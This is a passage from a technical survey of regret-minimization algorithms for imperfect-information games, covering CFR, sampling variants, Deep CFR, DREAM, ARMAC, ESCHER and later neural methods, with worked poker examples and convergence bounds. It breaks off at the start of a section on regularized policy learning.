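The argument also concerns the average policies. The policy of the current iteration usually keeps changing and does not converge.

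### Counterfactual regret

Applying regret matching to whole deterministic policies is impractical because even Leduc poker has far too many of them. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed that a player can instead minimize a local regret at each information state separately.

The local quantity starts from the counterfactual value of an action a at an information state s:

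v(s, a) = sum over the histories h in s of w(h) × u(h, a)

Here u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking a at h and following the current policies afterwards. The weight w(h) is the probability of reaching h if the player always chose the actions leading there, while chance and the opponent behaved as usual. The value is "counterfactual" because it supposes that the player tried to reach s. If v(s) is the average of these values under the player's current policy, the regret from one iteration is

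r(s, a) = v(s, a) − v(s)

The counterfactual regret is the sum of r(s, a) over all iterations. CFR applies regret matching to these sums at each information state.

In Kuhn poker, suppose both players start by choosing at random. Player one holds the queen, has passed and now faces a bet. The opponent holds the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and player two bets half the time, so each history has weight 1/12. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its counterfactual value is 0. Folding loses 1 chip in both cases, so its value is −1/6. The random policy averages the two, for a value of −1/12. The regret is therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Because only calling has positive regret, player one will always call here on the next iteration.

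The first iteration also makes player one always bet the queen on the first move, so player one never faces this decision in the second iteration. CFR still updates the regrets there, because w(h) leaves out the player's own probability of passing. If w(h) included it, a player who stopped passing could never learn how good passing might become.

The player's total regret is at most the sum, over all the player's information states, of the largest positive counterfactual regret at each. To compare the current policy with any fixed alternative, we can switch the player to the alternative one decision at a time, starting from the first move. Each switch changes the expected payoff by the regrets of the alternative's actions at that depth, weighted by the probability that the alternative's own earlier choices lead there. The bound follows because this probability is at most 1 and is the same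 in every iteration. The argument requires perfect recall, which ensures that the player's own probability of reaching an information state is the same for every history in it.

Zinkevich and colleagues combine this with the bound for regret matching. If a player has N information states with at most A actions each, the average regret after T iterations is at most Δ × N × √A/√T, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information states and two actions, and payoffs range from −2 to 2. The bound therefore guarantees a total exploitability of 0.01 chips only after about 46 million iterations. Brown and colleagues report that convergence is much faster in practice.

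For each action at each information state, CFR stores the summed regret and a running total for the average policy. Its memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of information states, whereas the memory use of efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of that number, as Bowling and colleagues point out.

Most implementations update the players in turn because this is faster, but the cancellation above assumed that both players respond to each other's policies from the same round. When player two responds to player one's new policy instead, the two averages of the payoff no longer match. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) describes an example by Farina and colleagues in which both players have zero regret but exploitability stays at 0.5. The guarantee still holds for CFR because its updated policy is never worse against the opponent's current policy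 than the one it replaces, so the term left over from the mismatch can only reduce exploitability or leave it unchanged.

### Sampling the game tree

Plain CFR visits the whole game tree in each iteration. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues visit only a random part of it. To correct for the parts they skip, they divide each sampled payoff by the probability of sampling it, which is called importance weighting. If a line of play has a payoff of 2 and a 1/10 chance of being sampled, the algorithm records 20 when it samples that line and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is still 2 on average.

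External sampling tries every action of one player, the traverser, but samples a single action for the opponent and a single outcome for each chance event. The players take turns as the traverser. The probabilities of the opponent's actions and of chance events appear in both the counterfactual value and the sampling rate, so they cancel and the estimates need no large corrections. If both players make about equally many decisions, the number of positions visited in one iteration is proportional to the square root of the tree's size. With 95% probability, regret stays within a bound only about 7.3 times that of full CFR.

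Outcome sampling follows a single line of play from start to finish and updates only the information states along it. It doesn't need to return to a position and try another action, so it can learn from ordinary games against an opponent whose policy is unknown. The player must sometimes choose actions at random to keep every line of play possible. The regret bound has an extra factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any relevant line of play. In a long game, δ can be tiny.

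Lanctot and colleagues tested the methods on four games. In Goofspiel, where players secretly bid numbered cards for prizes, an iteration took 110 seconds with full CFR, 0.15 seconds with external sampling and 0.00015 seconds with outcome sampling. Full CFR visited 2.5 billion positions to reduce exploitability below 0.5, while both sampling methods needed a few million. Outcome sampling did best in Goofspiel but worse than full CFR in a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. External sampling beat full CFR by a wide margin in the other three games.

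### CFR in poker and the burden of card groupings

For limit Texas hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues first had to shrink the game, a step called abstraction. They scored each hand by the expected square of its final chance of winning. A hand sure to end with an even chance scores 0.25, while a hand equally likely to become a certain winner or a certain loser scores 0.5. In each of the four betting rounds, they divided the hands into ten equal groups by this score and treated all hands in a group alike. This left 57 million information states, about one for every 5.6 million in the full game.

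After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the policy had an exploitability of 2.2 mbb/g within the simplified game. That figure applies only to opponents who use the same hand groups, and an opponent who can tell the hands in a group apart may win much more.

Eight years later, Bowling and colleagues essentially solved limit hold'em without such groups, merging only hands that are strategically identical. Their variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration. In the example above, folding's total of −8 would become 0, so folding would regain some probability the first time it did better than the player's mixture. The run took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores and reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, just under the threshold of 1 for calling the game essentially solved.

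No-limit hold'em was still far too large for this approach. In 2017, the program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player version, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Libratus used a simplified game to compute a "blueprint", a policy that was detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones. It refined the later-round policy during play.

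Experts had to design the groupings for each game. Brown and colleagues note that the groups can hide important distinctions, and that choosing good ones requires already knowing the equilibrium. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, adds that policies computed this way are highly exploitable in full no-limit hold'em, and that the groups are hard to build for many games other than poker. A neural network can instead learn which situations are alike. In 2015, Waugh and colleagues had already estimated regrets with regression trees, a simpler learning method, but they relied on hand-made features and full passes through the game tree, and tested only very small games.

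### One iteration of Deep CFR

Deep CFR replaces the table of regrets with a value network for each player. The network takes an information state and outputs an estimated advantage for each action, and regret matching turns these advantages into a policy. At the start, the networks output zero for every input.

Each iteration starts with one player as the traverser. The program makes a fixed number of external-sampling passes through the game, 10,000 in the main Flop Hold'em experiment. At chance events and the opponent's decisions, it samples one branch. At the traverser's decisions, it tries every legal action and gets a payoff for each. Suppose the current policy folds with probability 0, calls with probability 2/3 and raises with probability 1/3, and the three branches return −1, 1 and 4. The policy's value is 2/3 + 4/3 = 2, so the sampled advantages are −3, −1 and +2. The program stores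 these with the information state and the iteration number in the traverser's reservoir buffer, which holds up to 40 million entries. It then passes the value 2 up the tree to the previous decision.

Next, the program discards the traverser's old value network and trains a new one from random weights on the whole buffer, with 4,000 updates on batches of 10,000 entries. Because training minimizes squared error, the ideal output at each information state is the average of the advantages stored for it across all iterations so far.

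This average can replace CFR's summed regret. An information state enters the buffer more often when the opponent's play is more likely to lead there, so the sampling frequency supplies the weight in CFR's formula. The average is then the summed regret divided by a number that is the same for every action. Regret matching depends only on ratios, so the division doesn't change the policy. For example, regrets of 0.06, 0.03 and −0.04 give the same policy as 6, 3 and −4. Dividing also makes the network easier to train, because CFR's weights vary over many orders of magnitude in a large game.

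The other player then becomes the traverser. During each traversal, the program also uses a second reservoir buffer to store the opponent's action probabilities at each opponent information state it visits. After the last iteration, it trains a policy network to reproduce these probabilities. The network approximates the average policy, which the program uses to play.

Deep CFR also weights iteration t by t, both in the regrets and in the average policy. Brown and Sandholm (2018) introduced this linear weighting, among other ways of discounting early iterations, in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*. Early policies are close to random, and with equal weights their effect fades slowly. After 100 iterations, the first ten make up 10% of an equal-weight average but only about 1% of a linear one. Steinberger reports that linear weighting can make tabular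 CFR up to 100 times faster in some large games. In Deep CFR, it sped up training but reached a similar final exploitability to equal weighting.

Brown and colleagues found that other details also affected Deep CFR's exploitability. It ended about 50% higher when they kept training the same network instead of retraining from scratch, perhaps because the network got stuck in solutions to earlier training targets. When all regrets are negative, Deep CFR picks the action with the highest estimated advantage. Exploitability ended 50% higher when they used the standard rule of playing at random in that case. When they replaced the reservoir with a buffer of recent samples, exploitability began to rise once the buffer was full.

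### The convergence theorem

Brown and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, each player's average regret after T iterations is at most

(1 + √2/√(ρK)) × Δ × N × √A/√T + 4N × √(A × Δ × ε)

As before, Δ is the range of payoffs, N is the number of the player's information states, and A is the largest number of actions. K is the number of passes per iteration. The error ε is the largest gap, over all iterations, between the value network's squared error on its buffer and the lowest squared error any function could achieve. Noise in the samples does not add to ε, because no function could fit it.

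The first term is the bound for external sampling and shrinks to zero as the number of iterations T grows. The second does not depend on T, so if the networks always fit their data imperfectly, the guarantee stops at a fixed distance from equilibrium. Halving the second term requires reducing ε fourfold.

In the Deep CFR experiments, making fewer passes through the game tree per iteration slowed convergence but led to the same final exploitability. Fewer training updates per network did not change the speed of convergence but raised the final exploitability. Larger networks helped up to a certain size.

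The theorem does not guarantee the performance of the tested program. The second term of its bound is proportional to the number of information states, and Flop Hold'em has over a billion of them, so the bound exceeds any possible loss unless the fit is almost perfect. The proof also assumes that the buffers never fill up, and it doesn't cover linear weighting. The bound applies to the exact average of the policies, so it excludes errors in the final policy network.

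### Results against NFSP and card groupings

In Flop Hold'em, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/g, compared with 47 for NFSP. Brown and colleagues used the same network design for both and gave NFSP the best settings from a search. Their exploitability figures add both players' gains, so a best-responding opponent who alternated seats would win about 18 mbb/g from Deep CFR. Steinberger considers 10 mbb/g a good margin between human players of limit hold'em, so this is still a real weakness. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about 2 mbb/g.

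Deep CFR came close to the exploitability of CFR run with 3.6 million hand-designed groups. It needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than CFR run on the game without groups. The reduction in computing time was smaller, because both neural methods spend most of their time training networks.

In limit hold'em, which has four betting rounds, Brown and colleagues evaluated the neural methods only through direct matches. The opponents included policies that CFR computed for three simplified versions of the game, of different sizes. The table gives each neural method's average winnings in mbb/g, with a margin of error of 2.

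| Opponent | NFSP | Deep CFR |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | – | +43 |
| Deep CFR | −43 | – |
| CFR, 3.3 million groups | −40 | +6 |
| CFR, 33 million groups | −49 | −6 |
| CFR, 330 million groups | −55 | −11 |

Polaris, the program that beat professionals in 2007, used simplified games with about 300 million groups. Deep CFR used no poker-specific groupings and lost by only 11 mbb/g to a policy of that size. However, this result, like those of NFSP's earlier matches, does not measure exploitability.

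### Single Deep CFR

Deep CFR uses value networks to approximate the regrets, then a policy network to approximate the average of the resulting policies from a limited sample. Steinberger's Single Deep CFR removes the second approximation by keeping the value network from every iteration. Before each game, the program draws one of these networks, with probability proportional to its iteration number, and uses that network's policy until the game ends.

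Steinberger proved that, with perfect value networks, drawing one policy per game in this way makes Single Deep CFR play exactly the average policy of linear CFR, and that an opponent could not detect the random draw from its play. Deep CFR's policy network has no such guarantee even with perfect value networks, because a finite number of passes can miss information states that belong in the average.

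The networks take little space to store. Each is less than 400 kilobytes, so 25,000 would fit in 10 gigabytes. In Steinberger's main experiment, all the stored networks took 120 megabytes of disk, while each buffer for training a policy network needed about 25 gigabytes of memory. Keeping only a random sample of the networks worked less well. In Leduc poker, exploitability levelled off and fluctuated with up to 1,000 networks kept. Computing the exact probabilities at one information state also takes longer, typically a few seconds in poker, because the program must run every stored network.

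Steinberger compared the methods using the same value networks for both, so any difference came from how they formed the average strategy. In Leduc poker, Single Deep CFR had lower exploitability, even though the networks and buffers were very large for the game, which should have favored Deep CFR. It also clearly beat Deep CFR in direct matches in a version of Flop Hold'em with five community cards instead of three. The two policies differed more as a hand went on. The total difference in their action probabilities was about 0.01 at a player's first decision and about 0.18 after five actions. In a larger variant of Leduc with twelve ranks, the two methods were closer in exploitability. Steinberger suggests that small errors in the probabilities reveal less about a player's hand when there are more possible cards.

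Both methods still depend on external sampling, which takes far more computation when players have many actions. If the traverser makes five decisions with three actions each, a pass follows 243 branches. With 50 actions each, it follows over 300 million. External sampling also requires a simulator, because the program must return to a position and try a different action. Outcome sampling avoids both problems, but its estimates are much noisier, and Steinberger and colleagues designed DREAM in 2020 to reduce that noise. Others have kept improving neural forms of CFR, most recently in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025).

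## DREAM: regret minimization without a simulator, 2020 to 2023

With outcome sampling, CFR doesn't need the simulator that Deep CFR requires, but its estimates are very noisy. Researchers call this kind of learning model-free because it uses only complete games, with one action taken at each decision. In June 2020, Steinberger and colleagues introduced DREAM, which combines outcome sampling with neural networks and a learned correction that removes much of the noise. DREAM still has to multiply some of its training data by large factors. Two successors, ARMAC and ESCHER, avoid this by relying more heavily on a network's estimates.

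### What a single sampled action costs

In the earlier Deep CFR example, the player's policy calls with probability 2/3, raises with probability 1/3 and never folds. Folding returns −1, calling returns 1 and raising returns 4. Deep CFR tries all three actions and records advantages of −3, −1 and +2.

A model-free learner tries only one action. Suppose it explores by picking an action uniformly at random half the time and following its policy otherwise, so that it folds with probability 1/6, calls with probability 1/2 and raises with probability 1/3. If it raises, importance weighting gives raising an estimated value of 4 ÷ 1/3 = 12 and the other two actions a value of 0. The policy's estimated value is 4, and the estimated advantages of folding, calling and raising are −4, −4 and +8. If it calls, the estimated advantage of raising is −1.33, although raising is the best action. These errors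 cancel out over many games, but a neural network has to learn from the individual estimates.

The problem gets worse in longer games, because the divisor is the product of the player's sampling probabilities over the whole game. If a player makes ten decisions and samples each action with probability 1/3, the program multiplies the payoff by 59,049. Single Deep CFR performed poorly when Steinberger and colleagues tested it with outcome sampling and no further correction.

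### Learned baselines

The correction comes from work on CFR with tables. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, gave every action a baseline, which is a guess at its value made before the result is known. The program keeps the guess for actions it did not try and corrects the guess for the action it did try. If b is the baseline, v the observed result and q the probability of sampling the action, the estimate is

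b + (v − b)/q if the program sampled the action, and b if it did not.

If b = 2, v = 5 and q = 0.25, the estimate is 2 + 3/0.25 = 14 in a quarter of games and 2 in the rest, so its mean is 5, the true value. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 27. Without a baseline, the estimate is 20 or 0, with the same mean but a variance of 75.

The variance equals (v − b)² × (1 − q)/q, so it depends on how wrong the guess is. A perfect guess has no variance, while a guess of −5 would raise it to 300. The mean is correct in every case. (The DREAM paper prints its own version of the formula with a minus sign before the correction. That would give −10 or 2 here, with a mean of −1. The general formula earlier in the same paper has the plus sign.)

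In a game with several moves, v is usually an estimate too. Schmid and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game, using the corrected value of each position as the result for the action that led there. This is called bootstrapping, and it carries both the benefit of good baselines and any errors up the tree. If the 5 in the example were an estimate with a variance of 27, dividing by q would multiply that variance by four, and the total variance would rise from 27 to 135.

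Schmid and colleagues used a running average of past values as the baseline and needed 250 times fewer iterations than plain sampling to reach the same exploitability on Leduc poker. This speedup came from combining the baselines with CFR+, which had not previously worked better than ordinary CFR when sampling. After a million iterations, the learned baselines did almost as well as exact values. Most of the gain disappeared without bootstrapping, or with one baseline per information state instead of one per action.

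These baselines were defined on information states. Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, generalized the idea and proved that the predictive baseline is optimal under certain sampling schemes. DREAM uses neural-network baselines that depend on the full history.

### One iteration of DREAM

As in Deep CFR, the players take turns as the traverser. In each iteration, the program plays a fixed number of complete games, 900 in Leduc poker and 50,000 in Flop Hold'em. At each of its decisions, the traverser picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy. The opponent always follows its current policy, so its actions need no correction for sampling.

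The current policy comes from an advantage network through regret matching, as in Deep CFR.

A separate network, the Q-baseline, estimates the value of each action from the information states of both players, which in poker include both private hands. A player could not see both hands in a real game, but the program only needs the baseline in training, when it plays both sides. "Model-free" here therefore means that DREAM learns without a simulator that can rewind, not that it learns from one player's view alone.

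After each game, the program works backwards from the payoff and computes a baseline-adjusted value for every action at each of the traverser's decisions. In the example above, suppose the Q-baseline estimates −1 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising. Only the estimate for raising is wrong. For each action the program might sample, the table lists the advantages it would record for folding, calling and raising, in that order.

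| Sampled action | Probability | Without a baseline | With the Q-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1/6 | −6, 0, 0 | −2.67, −0.67, +1.33 |
| Call | 1/2 | −1.33, +0.67, −1.33 | −2.67, −0.67, +1.33 |
| Raise | 1/3 | −4, −4, +8 | −3.67, −1.67, +3.33 |
| Average | | −3, −1, +2 | −3, −1, +2 |

Both columns average to the advantages that Deep CFR would have found by trying every action. With the baseline, each individual game also puts the three actions in the right order.

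The program then updates the Q-baseline on a circular buffer of 200,000 recent steps. The target for an action is the reward it brought plus the network's estimate of the next position's value, averaged over the current policy's actions there. Training continues from the previous iteration's weights, with 1,000 small updates.

Before training the advantage network on the recorded advantages, DREAM must correct for how often the traverser reached each information state. Suppose the traverser reached a state with probability 0.9 in one iteration and 0.01 in another, and the opponent's play made it equally likely both times. Calling had an advantage of +1 in the first iteration and −2 in the second. CFR adds these up to −1, so the player should not call. But the first iteration supplies 90 times as many entries to the buffer, and their plain average is about +0.97. DREAM therefore divides each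 entry's training weight by the traverser's probability of reaching the state, which gives weights of about 1.1 and 100. This corrects the average, but the result now depends on a few entries with large weights, and the Q-baseline does not change those weights.

DREAM also uses linear weighting, and for play it draws one of its stored advantage networks before each game, as Single Deep CFR does.

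DREAM does not reduce the noise from chance events such as card deals. Schmid and colleagues also used baselines for these events, which requires knowing the probability of every possible card. DREAM omits these baselines to stay model-free.

### What the theorem guarantees

Steinberger and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − p, the average regret of a player after T iterations is at most

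(Δ/√T) × (N × √A + 2 × (A/ε)^d × √(2 ln(1/p)))

As in the Deep CFR bound, Δ is the payoff range, N is the number of information states and A is the number of actions. The largest number of decisions the player can face in one game is d. The first term is the ordinary CFR bound, and the second accounts for sampling one action at a time. Exploration ensures that the traverser samples every action with probability at least ε/A, so even the least likely line of play has probability at least (ε/A)^d. The theorem allows for the largest correction this could require.

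Average regret shrinks as 1/√T, but the second term grows exponentially with the length of the game. With three actions and ε = 0.5, the factor (A/ε)^d is 1,296 for four decisions and about 3.7 × 10^15 for twenty. Even with four decisions, because of this term alone, it takes about 400 billion iterations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an average regret below 1% of the payoff range. The Flop Hold'em training run had around 500 iterations of 50,000 games each, so the theorem cannot explain its results.

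The bound also does not depend on the quality of the baseline. An older bound that Schmid and colleagues quote includes the variance of the estimates, so under that bound a better baseline gives faster convergence.

The theorem assumes that the regrets record the samples exactly. As in Deep CFR, imperfect networks add a constant to the average regret, and the conclusion applies only to the average policy in two-player zero-sum games. Steinberger and colleagues point out that the exploring policy used in the training games may have arbitrarily high regret.

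### Results in Leduc and Flop Hold'em

Steinberger and colleagues compared DREAM with Single Deep CFR and NFSP. They ran each setting three times independently and counted the game states each method observed. In Leduc, one pass of Single Deep CFR visits about 2.6 times as many states as one game of DREAM, so they gave Single Deep CFR 346 passes per iteration and DREAM 900 games.

In Leduc poker, DREAM matched Single Deep CFR, which needs a simulator. DREAM also reached the same exploitability as NFSP with about 100 times fewer samples.

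In Flop Hold'em, exploitability was measured by training a deep Q-learning program against the frozen policy, which gives only a lower bound. Each measurement took 12 hours on six processors and ended with a million hands, for a margin of error of about 5 mbb/g. Several separately trained opponents won similar amounts, but all used the same learning method and may have missed the same weaknesses. By this measure, DREAM was far less exploitable than NFSP after several days of training. NFSP used settings that its designers had chosen for limit hold'em, a similar but larger game, and tuning them for Flop Hold'em might have narrowed the gap.

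Further experiments in Leduc varied the exploration rate, the number of games per iteration and the amount of training for each network. The Q-baseline needed few updates per iteration, so it added little computing time. Steinberger and colleagues suggest that its targets change only slightly from one iteration to the next, and that small errors in it may matter little compared with the game's remaining randomness. They also compared restarting the advantage network from random weights every iteration, as in Deep CFR, with restarting it every tenth iteration or never. The network received 3,000 updates in an iteration that began with a restart and 500 in any other.

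### ARMAC: replaying old policies

Two months after DREAM, *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) described ARMAC, a method that needs no importance weights. ARMAC stores a random sample of up to 1,024 of its past policies, instead of past data, and replays them.

In each training game, the program draws one of the opponent's past policies at random. The learning player follows an exploratory policy that does not depend on which one was drawn. A value network, or critic, saved with the old policy estimates the advantage of every action at each of the learning player's decisions. A second network learns the average of these advantages at each information state. Like DREAM's baseline, the critic sees both players' information.

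This solves the problem of the 0.9 and 0.01 because all past iterations now share the same exploratory policy for the learning player. The player's probability of reaching an information state is therefore the same in every iteration and cancels in regret matching. The opponent's past policies still reach the state with their own probabilities, which is the weighting that CFR requires. Gruslys and colleagues proved that, if the networks are accurate, regret matching on these averages gives the same policy as CFR.

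DREAM's estimates are right on average even when the Q-baseline is wrong, because the payoff corrects them. ARMAC uses its critic's values without this correction, so its estimates are biased. Gruslys and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's errors go directly into the regrets.

In tests on three small games, ARMAC's final exploitability (measured as the sum of both players' gains) was 0.18 in Leduc poker, 0.5 in a version of the bidding game Goofspiel and 0.095 in Liar's Dice. It did better than NFSP in Liar's Dice and worse in Goofspiel. In all three games, it did clearly better than a method that used outcome sampling with learned baselines.

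That last method resembles DREAM, but its results differed significantly from those Steinberger and colleagues had reported for outcome sampling. Gruslys and colleagues suggest this may be because the DREAM experiments used a larger network with inputs designed for poker, about 12 times as many training examples over the same number of iterations, linear weighting, and stored networks for the average policy. Some of DREAM's strength in poker may therefore come from these choices rather than the algorithm itself.

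ARMAC's largest test was two-player no-limit hold'em with only four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, bet everything), which has about 4.4 × 10^13 information states. Its opponent was local best response, a program that is given ARMAC's action probabilities, looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest with a poker rule of thumb. ARMAC beat this program by an average of 519 chips per hand when the program could use all four actions, but lost 46 chips per hand, after 18 days of training, when the program could only fold or call. A true best response would never do worse with more actions, so ARMAC's win reflects the weakness of the test opponent more than the strength of ARMAC. The loss of 46 chips per hand is a lower bound on how much a true best response would win.

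### ESCHER: a fixed sampling policy

*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) made two changes to DREAM. The player whose regrets the program is updating samples actions from the same fixed policy in every iteration. This policy was uniformly random in the experiments. The program also uses the value network's output directly as the estimate, without correcting it by the payoff.

The fixed policy handles the reach weights more simply than ARMAC does. If a player reaches an information state with probability 1/4 in every iteration, the advantages of +1 and −2 enter the buffer equally often. Their average is −0.5, so regret matching produces the same policy as it would from CFR's total of −1. Some information states appear more often than others, but no entry needs a large weight.

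With b = 2 and v = 5, the second change makes the program record 2 every time. The variance is zero, but the estimate is always 3 too low. DREAM would record either 14 or 2 and be right on average. ESCHER therefore depends on an accurate value network, and each iteration uses as many games to train that network as to collect regrets.

To separate the effects of the two changes, McAleer and colleagues also tested ESCHER with one of DREAM's features put back. They measured the variance of all regret estimates in an iteration and averaged it over the first five, in games where players cannot see all of the opponent's pieces.

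| Game | ESCHER | ESCHER with a bootstrapped baseline | ESCHER with reach weights | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4×4 board | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5×5 board | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

Most of DREAM's variance came from the reach weights, and the baseline cannot reduce that part. The bootstrapped baseline also added some variance, because its learned estimates are imperfect and each step back up the game tree divides their error by another sampling probability. Low variance does not make the estimates correct, since a network that makes the same error every time has zero variance.

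With tables and exact values, ESCHER performed about as well as DREAM and plain outcome sampling on Leduc poker, Battleship and Liar's Dice, even though its variance was far lower. McAleer and colleagues suspect that high variance mainly harms neural networks, because it makes their training unstable unless the buffers are extremely large.

In direct matches, the neural version of ESCHER performed about as well as DREAM and NFSP in phantom tic-tac-toe and beat both on the larger Dark Hex board. In dark chess, it beat both in more than 90% of matches, while DREAM and NFSP played no better than a random player. However, the dark chess networks received only the current observation and no record of earlier moves, so McAleer and colleagues did not expect any method to learn strong play. They also cut DREAM's training from 4,000 batches to 500 to avoid running out of memory. Exploitability could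 not be measured exactly in any of these large games.

ESCHER's theorem has the same form as DREAM's. With exact values, average regret shrinks as 1/√T with high probability, multiplied by a constant inversely proportional to the smallest probability with which the fixed policy reaches any information state. If a player always has three actions and picks uniformly, the probability of following a particular line to the twentieth decision is about one in 1.2 billion. Although ESCHER no longer has to multiply a rare result by a billion, it still has to visit the state. Rudolph and colleagues identify this as its main weakness, because uniform play makes it hard to cover the lines that matter. In their 2025 comparison, which did not include DREAM, ESCHER did not outperform generic policy gradient methods.

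Errors in the value network add a term equal to the largest error times the number of information states. McAleer and colleagues add this term once to the total regret, but an error that recurs in every iteration accumulates, so it is safer to treat the term as a constant in the average regret, like the one that imperfect networks add for DREAM.

### Neural CFR in 2025 and 2026

Deep CFR, DREAM and ESCHER all estimate regrets by fitting one network to samples from all past iterations. This works for plain and linear CFR, whose regrets are weighted sums of those samples. Faster tabular variants such as CFR+ also reset negative totals to zero in every iteration. A network can't recover the resulting totals from the samples alone, because they depend on what the total was at each step.

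*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* solves this by training each new network on the output of the previous one. To compute the target for each action, the program takes the previous total, sets it to zero if it is negative, multiplies it by a discount slightly below one, and adds the new sampled advantage. Suppose the previous totals for two actions are +6 and −4, the discount is 0.9, and the new advantages are −1 and +2. The new totals are 4.4 and 2, so the player will choose the second action nearly a third of the time. Under plain CFR, the totals would be 5 and −2, and the player would still never choose the second action. The program empties the advantage buffer after each iteration, since the previous network already contains the history.

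The method takes its Q-baseline from DREAM instead of using ESCHER's direct estimates, which need an accurate value network that takes a long time to train. It also drops the reach weights and trains the network on plain advantages. This keeps the targets in a similar range at every information state, but it weights the iterations differently from CFR because the opponent's probability of reaching a state changes over time. The paper's two theorems describe what the networks learn to predict and do not prove convergence.

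One version, VR-DeepDCFR+, works as above, and the other, VR-DeepPDCFR+, adds a network that predicts the next iteration's advantages. Both approached equilibrium faster than DREAM in most of eight small and medium games, with four runs each. In Flop Hold'em, after 100 million sampled games, they won 11.6 and 11.3 chips per hand on average against five hand-written programs with different styles, while DREAM lost 2.0 with a margin of error of 3.1. These opponents follow fixed rules, so the result does not measure exploitability. DREAM also ran with general settings taken from another method and a network of 128 units per layer, rather than the settings its designers had chosen for this game.

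To reduce noise in the sampling itself, *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) trains a network that chooses which actions to sample. The training objective rewards staying close to the current policy and penalizes large importance weights. Another network learns to predict the size of these weights.

*Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) addresses the noise from card deals, which DREAM does not, but it uses tables and external sampling. For each chance event, the program keeps a number between 0 and 1. At each visit, it adds about 0.618, drops the whole part, and uses the remainder to pick the card. Every card keeps its correct probability, but the deals spread out more evenly than independent draws would. After N visits, the error in the card frequencies is at most proportional to (log N)/N,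 instead of the usual 1/√N. The method reduced final exploitability by about 28% in Kuhn poker and 25% in Leduc, but made no clear difference in Liar's Dice, a reduced Flop Hold'em or the closing stages of no-limit hands. It requires control over the deck, which a model-free learner does not have.

A learner without a simulator can also build one from sampled play. *NashDreamer* trains a network to imitate the game and then uses it to generate additional practice games. The network must take both players' actions as input, because otherwise it cannot separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. NashDreamer trains its policy mainly with R-NaD, a regularized policy gradient method, instead of CFR.

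## Regularization: making the current policy converge, from R-NaD to policy-gradient proofs, 2020 to 2026

Fictitious play and CFR guarantee only that the average policy approaches equilibrium, while the current policy may keep changing forever. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind showed that a small change to the rewards makes the current policy converge, so there is no need to compute an average. Their method, Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), later trained DeepNash, the first program to play the board game Stratego at the level of human experts. Other researchers used the same idea in simpler policy gradient methods and, from 2024, proved that such methods converge in games with hidden information.

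### Why averaging is awkward for neural networks

Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their policies, so Deep CFR trains a second network to approximate the average policy, while DREAM stores its old networks. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) point out in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that training a second network adds error and storing old networks quickly becomes resource-intensive in large games.

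The current policy is not a safe substitute for the average policy. It can move away from equilibrium even while the average approaches it, as Perolat, Munos and colleagues note in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020).

### Why learning goes in circles

Matching pennies shows the problem. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. Player one wins a point if the choices match, and player two wins a point if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

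In Follow the Regularized Leader, each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and turns the totals into probabilities with the softmax function. This rule has low regret, so the players' average policies approach equilibrium. To see what the current policies do, suppose the players update continuously, in extremely small steps, starting with player one choosing heads 80% of the time and player two 50%.

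Player two now earns more with tails and shifts towards it. Player one, who wants to match, follows. When player one is down to 50% heads, player two is at 20%. Player one keeps moving and reaches 20% as player two returns to 50%. Player two then climbs to 80%, player one follows again, and both return to where they started.

If p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It is 0.04 at the start of this example and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players can never get there. Nor do they get closer, since the total KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policies stays constant too. (The KL divergence from one policy to another is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and is zero only when the two are the same.)

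Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in 2018 that this happens in all one-shot zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Perolat and colleagues extended the result to games with several moves and hidden information. They first show that the learning rule preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points may change shape but never shrinks and cannot collapse onto an equilibrium. They then show that the totals stay within a bounded region when the equilibrium uses every action. Henri Poincaré proved that a process with both properties keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point, a behavior called Poincaré recurrence.

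The second step can fail if the equilibrium always picks one particular action, because the total for that action can then grow without limit and the policy can converge. Kuhn poker lies outside the theorem because its equilibria never call with the jack. Volume preservation alone still rules out convergence to any equilibrium that uses every action.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

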